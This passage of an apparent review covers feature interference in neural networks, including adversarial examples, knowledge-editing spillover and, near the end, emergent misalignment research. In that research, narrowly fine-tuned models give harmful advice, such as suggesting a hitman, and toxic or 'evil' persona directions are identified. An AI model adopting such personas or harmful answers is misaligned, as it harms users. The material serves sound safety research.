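Crosstalk might even help when signals are correlated. Vemparala, Valiya Parambathu and colleagues (2022), in *An Evolutionary Paradigm Favoring Cross Talk between Bacterial Two-Component Signaling Systems*, simulated bacteria that receive two signals. When the second signal always followed the first, the fittest bacteria let the first kinase partly activate the second regulator, which prepared them for the second signal. This crosstalk was most beneficial when it was about 26 percent as efficient as the reaction between matched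 partners. Crosstalk in the other direction was harmful, and when the signals came in random order, bacteria without any crosstalk did best.

This is the closest biological parallel to "December" and "Christmas", although the bacterial leak predicts a later signal, while the word network fills in one that is already present. The evidence from real bacteria is suggestive. In the tuberculosis bacterium, about half of 23 known interactions were between proteins from different pathways, compared with about 3 percent of 850 in *E. coli*. All the crosstalk that Vemparala and colleagues could map in the tuberculosis bacterium ran in one direction, as their model predicts.

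### Receptors that respond to many signals

In animals, many receptors bind several signaling molecules, or ligands, and many ligands bind several receptors. The online Biocircuits textbook chapter *Promiscuous receptor-ligand interactions increase the bandwidth and specificity of cell-cell communication systems* uses bone morphogenetic proteins (BMPs) as its example. There are about 20 BMP ligands, which act in nearly every tissue. Each BMP receptor combines two types of subunit, one with four variants and the other with three, and different cells make different mixtures of these variants.

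All these combinations activate the same proteins inside the cell, but the cell can still respond to the ligands' proportions. Suppose two ligands bind a receptor equally well, but only the first activates it strongly. The second then blocks the first by occupying receptors, so the response depends on their ratio. Other combinations respond only when one ligand greatly outnumbers the other. The chapter describes a model by Su and colleagues in which different mixtures of two ligands could selectively activate eight cell types, more than would be possible if each ligand had its own receptor. The chapter draws a loose analogy with neural networks, where each unit also responds to many inputs with different strengths.

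A receptor can also separate signals by producing several outputs. The fraction of time a receptor is occupied depends only on a ligand's concentration divided by its dissociation constant, which is higher for weaker binding. A weak ligand at high concentration can therefore occupy the receptor for as much of the time as a strong one at low concentration. Kirby, Rothschild and colleagues (2019), in *Pleiotropy enables specific and accurate signaling*, modeled a receptor with two outputs, where one tracks the total time it is occupied and the other counts binding events. Ten events of ten seconds and a hundred events of one second give the same total time but different counts. Together, the outputs identify the ligand and its concentration. Four outputs can do this for a mixture of two ligands, but the estimates fail when the ligands bind with nearly equal strength.

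Comparing readouts works the same way in a network. Take two features of unit length with an overlap of 0.2. Their readouts are r₁ = f₁ + 0.2f₂ and r₂ = f₂ + 0.2f₁, so

f₁ = (r₁ − 0.2r₂)/0.96.

The false signal cancels completely. For an overlap of μ, the divisor is 1 − μ², so any other error in the readouts grows as the two directions become more alike. With more features than dimensions, there aren't enough independent readouts to cancel the false signals for every feature at once, but the method can work when only a few known features are active.

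### Telling useful overlap from tolerated overlap

In the 2025 retrospective by Bheda and colleagues, Bardwell thinks much of the crosstalk biologists see is probably proper signal integration that is supposed to happen in certain tissues at certain times. Some of the rest is low-level noise that cells can handle. Either kind can become harmful in disease.

Overlaps in a network could be divided in the same way, but not by speed or strength alone. CheA's true targets stand out because its other reactions are much slower, whereas some interference weights in language models are as large as real ones. Olah and colleagues proposed definitions of interference that lead to two other tests. One cancels the overlap's effect and measures the loss, and the other adds dimensions and continues training. The table lists the expected results, based on the experiments above.

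| Overlap | Loss when its effect is canceled | Overlap after adding dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated features in opposite directions | Same or slightly lower | Disappears |
| "December" and "Christmas" | Higher | Disappears |
| City directions that encode a map | Higher | Remains |

The two definitions disagree about the middle row. The overlap is real by the first definition because it helps the network it is in, but it is interference by the second because it helps only when space is short. The months in the word network did move toward right angles as the researchers added dimensions. The first definition is better for predicting what an existing model will do, and the second is better for finding what the model would compute if it had enough space.

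Prieto and colleagues made the most direct measurement so far, for "Beatles" and "Christmas", by comparing each word's readout with and without the other words. This comparison shows whether cross-talk helps on each input, but it requires knowing the correct value of every feature, which nobody knows for a language model. Effective interference, a measure from Costa and Tolooshams, can be estimated from a language model's activations. It accounts for how often features occur together, but it does not show whether the overlap helps.

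Changing the training data would test the cause more directly. Prieto and colleagues did this with artificial features, replacing the cycle of correlations with a figure of eight or a sphere. In networks with two or three dimensions, the learned overlaps changed to match. For a language model, researchers could train two copies from the same starting weights, one on ordinary text and one on text in which "December" and "Christmas" never appear together. If the overlap between the features for the two words shrank only in the second copy, their co-occurrence would be the likely cause of the overlap.

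## When does interference break through?

Helpful overlap fails when a feature appears without the features that usually accompany it. For example, the word network reads "Christmas" by itself as only 0.2. The other mechanisms can also fail when many features are active, when features appear in unfamiliar combinations, or when errors are large.

Suppose every overlap has size 0.01 and a threshold blocks false readings below 0.5. If the signs are random, a hundred fully active features cause a typical error of only 0.1. But 2,500 cause a typical error of 0.5, and about one inactive feature in six then passes the threshold. An unusual combination of far fewer features can also break through. Fifty are enough if their contributions to one readout all have the same sign, and in the pentagon two are enough. Correction can make large errors worse, as the rounding step designed by Hänni and colleagues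 does.

Training penalizes errors on common inputs, so ordinary text and images should rarely break these conditions. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors, may work by breaking the conditions.

### How small changes add up

Suppose an alteration changes n features by a small amount δ each, and each of them has an overlap of size e with the readout of some other feature. If all the contributions have the same sign, the false activation is

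nδe.

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical total is only √n·δe. For 10,000 features, with δ and e both equal to 0.01, each contribution is 0.0001. The typical random total is then 0.01, while the aligned total is 1, which looks like a fully active feature.

An alteration that people can't notice also has to be small overall. Suppose the changes to the features have a combined length of η, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. Spread evenly, this allows each feature to change by η/√n, so the aligned total becomes

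n · (η/√n) · e = √n·η·e.

If the signs are random, the typical total is ηe, regardless of how many features change. If the signs align, a million features with overlaps of 0.01 give a total of 10η. Changing the target feature directly by η would raise its readout by η, so spreading the change over the other features is ten times as effective. Since a typical overlap in m dimensions is about 1/√m, the aligned total for n features is about η√(n/m). On this estimate, vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of features per dimension. The estimate is idealized because it assumes that an alteration can change every feature separately, which real images may not allow.

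A negative bias suppresses cross-talk only while its total stays below a certain level, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. False activations that get through one layer can also add up in the next.

### Evidence from toy networks

Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition made their toy networks more vulnerable to small changes in the input, allowing changes up to a tenth the length of the average input vector. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

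Gorton and Lewis extended this test to 30 networks that each compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. They controlled superposition by changing how often the features were active. Using the same kind of alteration as Elhage and colleagues, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. With a more general kind of alteration, vulnerability still rose, but dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but it may occur because each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, so there are no small contributions to add up.

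They also tested the reverse direction with adversarial training, which trains a network on a mix of ordinary and altered inputs. The resulting networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much average interference as the robust one. Robust networks also resisted alterations better than their amount of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the overlaps probably matters too.

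Changing how often features are active also changes the data, which makes these networks hard to compare. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that avoids some of this difficulty. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence, so the researchers could recalculate it after any alteration. The table gives the share of altered inputs that the networks classified correctly.

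| Size of network | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes also make the choice harder, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. Two further tests come closer. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempts changed its answer without also changing the correct answer. When the researchers forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks involving the other classes did not alter that class's inputs. This is good evidence that attacks exploit overlap when it is available. However, as Shi and colleagues note, the first test gave the network more dimensions relative to the number of classes. It didn't remove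 overlap from a network that still had to store more features than dimensions.

Interference can also explain why an alteration designed for one network often fools another. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random seeds on three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its classes differently, and only 5 percent of successful alterations transferred to another network. When the inputs occurred in correlated pairs, 33 percent transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a cycle, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98 percent transferred.

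### Evidence from image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers to classify images, with a narrow layer just before the output. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an alteration that makes a network mistake one class for another would change its scores for all the other classes. For example, an alteration that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship".

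With ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects fell from 0.89 in two dimensions to 0.16 in ten. For a dataset with a hundred classes, it fell from 0.61 in 20 dimensions to 0.34 in 100. Fewer dimensions also went with a higher correlation when there was no narrow layer. Stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions that held 95 percent of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

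These correlations show that overlaps affect what an alteration does, but they don't show that overlaps make it more likely to succeed. Shi and colleagues report that the classifiers' robustness to attack stayed low and roughly flat as the narrow layer shrank. Either the extra overlap had little effect on robustness, or the classifiers were already too fragile for the test to detect an effect.

Gorton and Lewis studied versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, with different amounts of adversarial training. At the same number of active directions, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which could mean that those versions had less superposition. The researchers also found that, in the last group of layers, ordinary images activated 126 directions on average, compared with 128 for images altered by a weaker method and 351 for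 images altered by a strong one.

The strong alterations therefore seem to break the condition that few features are active. But this doesn't show that the extra features caused the errors, since an image that causes errors for some other reason might also activate more features. The reconstruction result is also indirect evidence. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation for it, but Shi and colleagues point out that the study didn't test for confounding factors.

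*Superposition as Lossy Compression* provides the main evidence against a simple link between robustness and less superposition. It estimates the number of effective features from each autoencoder direction's share pᵢ of the total activity:

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

F is 4 when four directions have equal shares, but about 1.2 when one has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each. Adversarial training reduced F by up to 60 percent in tasks with ten classes, but raised it to as much as twice its original value in tasks with two. In a ResNet-18 trained on small color photographs, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest ones. The rise disappeared in a network a quarter as wide. Networks with spare capacity may become robust by adding features, while those without it have to drop some.

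The two ResNet studies used different images and different measures, and neither measured interference directly. A network could store more features and still be more robust if the most harmful overlaps shifted to pairs of features that attackers can't easily exploit. Applying both measures to the same networks would show whether the results conflict.

### Why robustness training can reduce superposition

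In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network stop using the features that small alterations can easily change. Fewer features then have to share the same dimensions.

Elimadi again used toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. In the first experiment, where all features had the same range of values, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones. In the second, Elimadi divided the features in advance into 30 strong ones, with values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values up to 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. The ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels of sparsity.

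The second result follows partly from the setup. The alterations could be a tenth as long as the average input, which is about 0.9 to 1.4 with these settings. An alteration could therefore be more than four times as large as the highest value of a weak feature. The network gains little by keeping such a feature, since an attack can easily erase or fake it. The experiment shows that dropping fragile features can reduce superposition, but weakness may not be what makes features fragile in image classifiers. The explanation also doesn't cover the networks in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* whose feature counts rose.

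### Fragile patterns and other explanations

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed an influential alternative that does not depend on superposition. They argued that images contain patterns that people can't see but that predict the correct label. A classifier learns these patterns because they are useful, and a small change to the image can replace the pattern for one class with the pattern for another.

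Their test uses deliberately mislabeled images. Researchers alter a picture of a dog so that a classifier classifies it as a cat, then label it "cat", although it still looks like a dog. They train a new classifier only on such images and test it on ordinary ones. If it does better than chance, the alterations must contain patterns that also help classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the better-than-chance result on small photographs, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the test to five sets of medical images.

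Fragile patterns might also cause ordinary errors. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust classifiers do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to fragile patterns that mislead the standard classifiers.

But Crawford and colleagues found that fragile patterns don't explain every adversarial example. They compared ordinary adversarial examples with ones designed to fool a single network but not other networks trained in the same way. They flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recolored the images, as they had during training. Afterward, 95.1 percent of the ordinary examples kept their false label, compared with only 3.9 percent of the network-specific ones. Most of the network-specific examples, 85.7 percent, returned to the correct label. A new classifier trained on the network-specific examples also didn't learn to classify ordinary images.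 They call the network-specific examples "adversarial bugs" and found that they are most common when the alterations are very small.

Such bugs resemble incidental interference, which depends on where training happened to put the feature directions. But interference can also produce weaknesses that transfer, as the 98 percent figure from Stevinson and colleagues shows. We therefore can't use transfer between networks to tell whether an adversarial example comes from a fragile pattern or from interference.

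The test with mislabeled images may not settle the question either. Gorton and Lewis argue that alterations that work through interference still activate combinations of useful features, so a new network could learn from them. Researchers could check this in the evidence-counting task, where they know what every input means. If a network trained on mislabeled inputs from that task classified ordinary inputs well, the same result with images wouldn't prove that fragile patterns were responsible.

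Other explanations of adversarial vulnerability concern geometry. One is that a classifier's boundaries lie close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead attributes adversarial examples to the high dimensionality of the sets of inputs that a network treats as the same concept. A third explanation is that squeezing information into few dimensions causes vulnerability, however the features are arranged. Stevinson and colleagues use three classes in a plane to show why the arrangement matters. The first two class directions are at right angles. If the third lies halfway between them, moving from the first toward the second doesn't change the third class's score. If it lies 45 degrees from the first, on the side away from the second, the same move lowers its score. An attack therefore affects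 the two networks differently, even though both have three classes in two dimensions.

These explanations can all be partly true. Separating interference from fragile patterns requires changing one while holding the other fixed.

| Experiment | Expected result if interference is the main cause | Expected result if fragile patterns are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the overlaps but keep the same features and number of dimensions | Much less vulnerable | Little change |
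| Remove fragile patterns from the training data but keep equally large overlaps | Little change | Much less vulnerable |

The first experiment isn't yet possible in a real classifier because nobody can reliably change overlaps without changing anything else. Researchers have tried something close to the second by building training images meant to contain only robust patterns. Crawford and colleagues found that a network trained normally on such images classified 2.0 percent of strongly altered images correctly, compared with 61.6 percent for an adversarially trained network. This could mean something other than fragile patterns causes much of the vulnerability. But Crawford and colleagues also found that the supposedly robust images still contained fragile patterns, and they did not measure overlaps.

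The toy experiments are strong evidence that interference can cause adversarial examples, because the evidence-counting task contains no misleading patterns for a network to learn. They don't show that adversarial examples require interference, and no one yet knows how much it contributes to the vulnerability of real image classifiers.

### When unreliable components outweigh reliable ones

Models also make mistakes on ordinary, unaltered inputs. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied mistakes on a task that looks trivial, closing the right number of parentheses in a line of code. For example, a line that begins `print(str(str(454` needs three closing parentheses. The models have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so they only have to choose the right token. The table gives their accuracy.

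| Model | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

To find out why the models fail, Rai and colleagues measured how much each attention head and neuron directly raised or lowered the scores of the four tokens. Most components that did well were accurate for only one number of parentheses. But one of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads was almost perfect for all four, which made it more accurate than the whole model. GPT-2 XL always failed when it needed three or four parentheses, yet one of its heads was accurate for one, two and three.

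A model's final score for a token is roughly the sum of what its components contribute, so many unreliable components can outweigh a reliable one. Suppose a reliable head adds 2 to the correct token's score, and ten unreliable components each add 0.25 to the same wrong token's score. The wrong token then scores higher, 2.5 to 2. Multiplying the reliable head's output by 1.5 raises the correct token's score to 3, above the wrong token's 2.5.

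Rai and colleagues did this in the real models by ranking the heads by reliability and multiplying the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening five heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy on three parentheses from 0 to 100 percent, and strengthening ten heads raised its accuracy on four parentheses from 0 to about 100 percent. With up to 60 strengthened heads, every model reached about 100 percent on every version of the task, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. The researchers could not explain this exception. GPT-2 Small has only one head that is accurate for four parentheses, but so does GPT-2 Medium, where the method worked.

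This is strong evidence that most of the models already contained what they needed to answer correctly. The choice of heads matters, though. When the researchers also strengthened five heads that do earlier steps of the task in GPT-2 Medium, accuracy on four parentheses fell from about 100 to 4 percent. The researchers also used simple, artificial lines of code, and they ranked and tested the heads on the same kind of line. The method helped less with arithmetic. Pythia's accuracy on multiplication rose from 14 to 35 percent, but GPT-2 XL still got every addition wrong.

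In the study's title, "interference" means competition between components, which need not come from overlapping directions. A head could read its input perfectly and still favor the wrong token because it learned a rule that works only for some inputs. Giving every feature its own dimension would not correct that rule.

Overlap might still contribute. Rai and colleagues found that many components raise the scores of right and wrong tokens together. One CodeLlama neuron, for example, raises the scores for both three and four parentheses. A neuron can write along only one direction, and this neuron's direction raises both scores. That could happen even if the two tokens' own directions were at right angles, but it would be harder to avoid if they were similar. False readings in their inputs could also make the unreliable heads favor the wrong token. Researchers could test this by removing those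 readings and checking which token the heads favor. If the heads still favored the wrong one, the error would come from their rules rather than from interference.

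## Why do weight edits and narrow fine-tuning spill over?

Adversarial images and unusual prompts change a network's input. Developers also change the network itself, for example by editing a few weights to correct a fact, or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. Both methods often alter behavior that nobody meant to change.

### What one edit does to other facts

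The last step of a feed-forward layer multiplies the neurons' outputs by a weight matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. Editing methods treat the neurons' outputs as a key k and the result as a value v, so that

v = Wk.

When a model reads "Vladimir Mayakovsky", for example, the key identifies the poet and the value adds information about him, such as that he spoke Russian. To make the model say that he spoke French, an editor needs a new matrix that turns the same key into a different value v*. If k has length one, the simplest solution is

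W + ukᵀ, with u = v* − Wk.

Here ukᵀ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢkⱼ. Multiplying it by k gives u, which is exactly the missing difference. But the new matrix also acts on every other key k′:

(W + ukᵀ)k′ = Wk′ + u(k·k′).

The other fact's value therefore shifts in the same direction as the edited one, scaled by the overlap between the two keys. Suppose the edit raises the score of "French" by 10 points relative to "Russian", and for another poet "Russian" is correct and leads by 2 points. If scores change in proportion to the values, an overlap of 0.02 raises "French" by 0.2 points for the second poet and leaves the answer unchanged, while an overlap of 0.3 raises it by 3 points and makes the answer wrong.

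The shifts add up over many edits. If the edits are equally large and push in unrelated directions, n edits with an overlap of 0.02 shift a bystander fact by about 0.02√n times as much as one edit shifts its own target. After 2,500 edits, the bystander fact has moved as far as an edited one. With an overlap of 0.3, this takes about 11 edits. If all the edits push the same way, it takes 50 edits at an overlap of 0.02 and 4 at 0.3.

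Some spillover is necessary. An edit that changes how a model completes "University of Washington is located in" should also change how it completes "University of Washington is based in", because both express the same fact. The edit has to carry over to other wordings of a fact but not to other facts.

### Overlap between stored facts

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, traced the failure of repeated editing to this overlap. They started from ROME, a widely used editing method, which replaces k in the update with C⁻¹k. The matrix C records how keys are distributed in ordinary text, so C⁻¹ shrinks the update along directions that many keys use. The share of an edit to k that reaches k′ is then

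p(k, k′) = (k·C⁻¹k′) / (k·C⁻¹k).

The researchers measured p between 128 facts in every layer of 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-13B. Most values were close to zero, but every layer had some large ones. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, 98 percent of an edit to Mayakovsky would reach the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and 87 percent of an edit to Bukovsky would reach Mayakovsky.

Larger models kept most facts further apart. Hu and colleagues infer this from kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from rare, extreme values. Kurtosis generally rose with size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, and they interpret the rise as weaker superposition. But kurtosis can also rise because a few pairs' overlaps become more extreme relative to the rest. Their lists of the largest overlaps, which count each pair in both directions, are easier to interpret. In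 the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the twentieth-largest overlap was still 0.61. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the 14 largest were all 1.00 and the next was 0.13.

Those 14 pairs probably overlap at GPT-J's first feed-forward layer because of spelling more than meaning. The names in every pair share an ending, as Mayakovsky and Bukovsky do, and Hu and colleagues took each key from the last token of the name. GPT-J runs attention and feed-forward layers side by side, so the input to its first feed-forward layer depends only on the current token, and the same token always produces the same key. The researchers attribute such pairs to related meanings, and were surprised to find "Windows 8.1" paired with "Mac OS X 10.1".

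The paper's conclusion that superposition is "the fundamental reason" for failure goes further than its evidence. The formula proves that overlapping keys cause spillover. The researchers edited GPT-J repeatedly until it forgot unrelated facts, but they did not test whether reducing the overlap would have prevented the forgetting. Each of these layers has thousands of neurons, enough for all 128 keys to be at right angles to one another, so overlap among the keys doesn't by itself show that the layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

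### Editing only unused directions

If spillover comes from overlap, an editor could avoid it by restricting each change to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. AlphaEdit, a 2025 method, does this with a matrix P that removes the used directions from a key k. The update becomes u(Pk)ᵀ, with u rescaled so that the edit still works. For any existing key k′, Pk′ is zero, so the shift u(k·Pk′) is also zero, and in theory the edit leaves everything else unchanged.

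In practice, each AlphaEdit edit still slightly affects existing knowledge. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) explains that the keys of existing knowledge usually extend at least slightly in every direction, so AlphaEdit counts a direction as unused if the keys extend along it by less than a chosen cutoff. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that AlphaEdit estimates the used directions from a limited sample of keys, which introduces further error.

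If only 4 percent of a new key's squared length lies in the allowed directions, u has to be 25 times as large to achieve the same edit, which multiplies any leak by 25. Liu and colleagues measured the total disturbance to existing knowledge in Llama-3-8B over 2,000 edits. The disturbance from AlphaEdit kept growing and often exceeded that from MEMIT, an older method that only penalizes such disturbance.

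Their own method, BetaEdit, combines the two approaches by restricting edits to little-used directions and penalizing the remaining leak. It also protects the keys of earlier edits and recalculates the allowed directions every 1,000 edits. The table gives the share of edited facts that the model returned correctly on CounterFact, a standard set of false facts for testing edits. All three methods protected earlier edits in some form and made one edit at a time.

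| Method | Edits | Qwen3-4B | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 5,000 | 85.3% | 74.5% | 87.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 5,000 | 0% | 95.9% | 0% |
| BetaEdit | 5,000 | 90.3% | 96.6% | 89.0% |
| MEMIT | 10,000 | 0% | 27.2% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 0% | 82.6% | 0% |
| BetaEdit | 10,000 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 73.2% |

After 300 edits, all three methods had scored at least 96.8 percent on every model, so a short test would not have shown the difference. A score of zero means the model had broken down altogether, not just that it had forgotten the edits.

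BetaEdit prevents this collapse but not the spillover. On CounterFact, Llama-3-8B gave the right answer for 21.8 percent of unrelated facts before editing and 10.2 percent after 10,000 edits. In Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 14.0 to 3.8 percent. On ZsRE, a second set of facts, the share did not fall in either model, so the damage depends on which facts one edits and tests.

### Why protecting old edits protects everything else

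Protecting earlier edits also preserved the models' general abilities, which surprised Liu and colleagues. They attribute this to a smaller total change in the weights. The sum of 2,000 updates of length 1 has a length of about 45 if they are all at right angles to one another, but about 634 if every pair has an inner product of just 0.1. Taking past keys into account removes much of this overlap, and they proved that the total change is then smaller, provided that the edits don't work against one another. Protecting randomly chosen keys instead slowed the growth of the total change somewhat but made the edits less successful.

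They also ran a test that changed little besides the overlap. Editing methods normally attach a fact to the last token of its subject, which differs from fact to fact. They instead used the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", so many edits had similar keys. With earlier edits protected, this change lowered Llama-3-8B's success rate from 96.8 to 54.7 percent after 300 edits, and from 95.6 percent to zero after 2,000. The other two models also collapsed.

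This is the best support so far for Hu and colleagues' claim that overlap makes repeated editing fail. The test is imperfect because models seem to retrieve facts at the subject, which may also make editing elsewhere harder. Hu and colleagues expected interference to grow without limit, but the later BetaEdit work shows that the choice of update can delay the collapse by thousands of edits, even though the model's existing facts overlap just as much.

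### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

Fine-tuning changes weights in a similar way. A basic training step on one example changes a layer's matrix by −ηgxᵀ, where x is the layer's input, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and η is the step size. The output for another input x′ shifts by −ηg(x·x′), which has the same form as the spillover from an edit. Fine-tuning might therefore cause scattered errors on inputs that happen to overlap with the training examples.

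In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found a more organized kind of spillover after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, 20 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. With GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50 percent.

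Models trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had explicitly asked for, for example to teach a class. The insecure code was the same with or without the request, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the answers imply.

Other narrow datasets have the same effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to the eight questions between 17 and 35 percent of the time. Models trained on good advice in the same fields did so at most 0.42 percent of the time.

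### The internal directions involved

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million directions to find the 1,000 whose activity increased most after training on bad advice. They then steered the original model with each of these directions and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest represented what they call a toxic persona. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

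Vetter and colleagues found similar directions in the four open models. One in Gemma 3 27B, which responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode, produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, more than any of the fine-tuning had. As a control, they randomly picked features from those whose activity had changed most. In the three models they report, the highest rate of misaligned answers averaged 0.2 percent or less for these features, compared with 2 to 5 percent for features selected by meaning. A feature whose activity changes a lot is therefore not necessarily responsible for the misalignment.

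Fine-tuning on different datasets also seems to change models in similar ways. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B with very small additions to the weights of nine layers. According to a summary by MATS, a research fellowship, they extracted a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned model and used it to remove the behavior from models trained on other datasets. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that the weight changes themselves point in similar directions across tasks.

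### Wrong targets and shared targets

Drugs can have side effects for two different reasons, and sildenafil (Viagra) illustrates both. It blocks PDE5, an enzyme that breaks down a molecule that relaxes blood vessels. It also blocks PDE6, a related enzyme in the retina, though less strongly, which is thought to be why some people temporarily see a blue tint. This is a wrong-target effect. Sildenafil can also cause headaches and flushing because PDE5 does the same job in blood vessels elsewhere in the body. This is a shared-target effect, because the intended enzyme has other roles.

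A more selective drug removes only the first kind. Tadalafil, which blocks PDE5 but hardly affects PDE6, rarely changes color vision but still causes headaches. Similarly, a perfectly selective drug against Ste11 in yeast would still disturb mating, filamentous growth and one branch of the stress response, because all three use Ste11.

In a network, spillover between facts whose keys happen to overlap is a wrong-target effect. If a model uses one feature, such as a malicious persona, to produce both insecure code and cruel advice, strengthening that feature promotes both behaviors, which is a shared-target effect. Giving every feature its own dimension would prevent the wrong-target effect but not the shared-target effect. Shared-target effects also differ from structural interference, in which related but distinct features share dimensions, because they involve a single feature.

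### Accidental overlap or a shared trait?

A shared trait better explains the pattern of harm than accidental overlaps do. Accidental overlaps should lead to unrelated mistakes, but these models give answers that fit a recognizable character. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, it too became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Reinforcement learning supplies only a score for each answer, far less information than a set of example answers, so Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training drew on something the model already represented.

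Fine-tuned copies of the same model inherit the same accidental overlaps between features, so different datasets could all spill over in the same direction by chance. Convergence between these copies is therefore weaker evidence that the spillover isn't accidental than convergence between separately trained models. Similar persona features did appear in GPT-4o, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which different companies trained separately, but this isn't conclusive because networks trained on data with similar correlations can learn similar overlaps.

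Some findings do fit an explanation based on overlap. Betley and colleagues found that misalignment became more common when they asked for answers in a format like that of the training data, such as Python code. Models that had seemed unaffected also gave misaligned answers in that format. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning shifts the activations for training and test prompts along partly shared directions, and that the activations before fine-tuning partly predict which answers will become misaligned. Minegishi and colleagues (2026), cited by Vetter and colleagues, found that training data is more likely to cause the effect if its features lie close to toxic ones. But closeness doesn't show whether an overlap is accidental. Features for insecure code and malice might lie close together because the two often appear together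 in text.

A single persona can't be the whole explanation either. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that fine-tuning also weakened some features, and that reactivating certain ones made the model behave better. Many of the most effective ones caused little misalignment when suppressed in the original model. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had generated from them did. Activating the harmful features during training is therefore not sufficient to cause misalignment.

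In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior separately. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse, so a rise from 20 to 60 percent counts as 0.5. The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8-27B may have scored so low because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

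The behaviors did not rise together, which suggests that the datasets strengthened several shared traits rather than a single persona. Two fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the usual eight questions typically differed by 0.28 on at least one behavior, four times the difference expected from measurement noise. Fine-tuning on insecure code, the original example, produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions across the eight models, but it still raised discrimination by 0.18.

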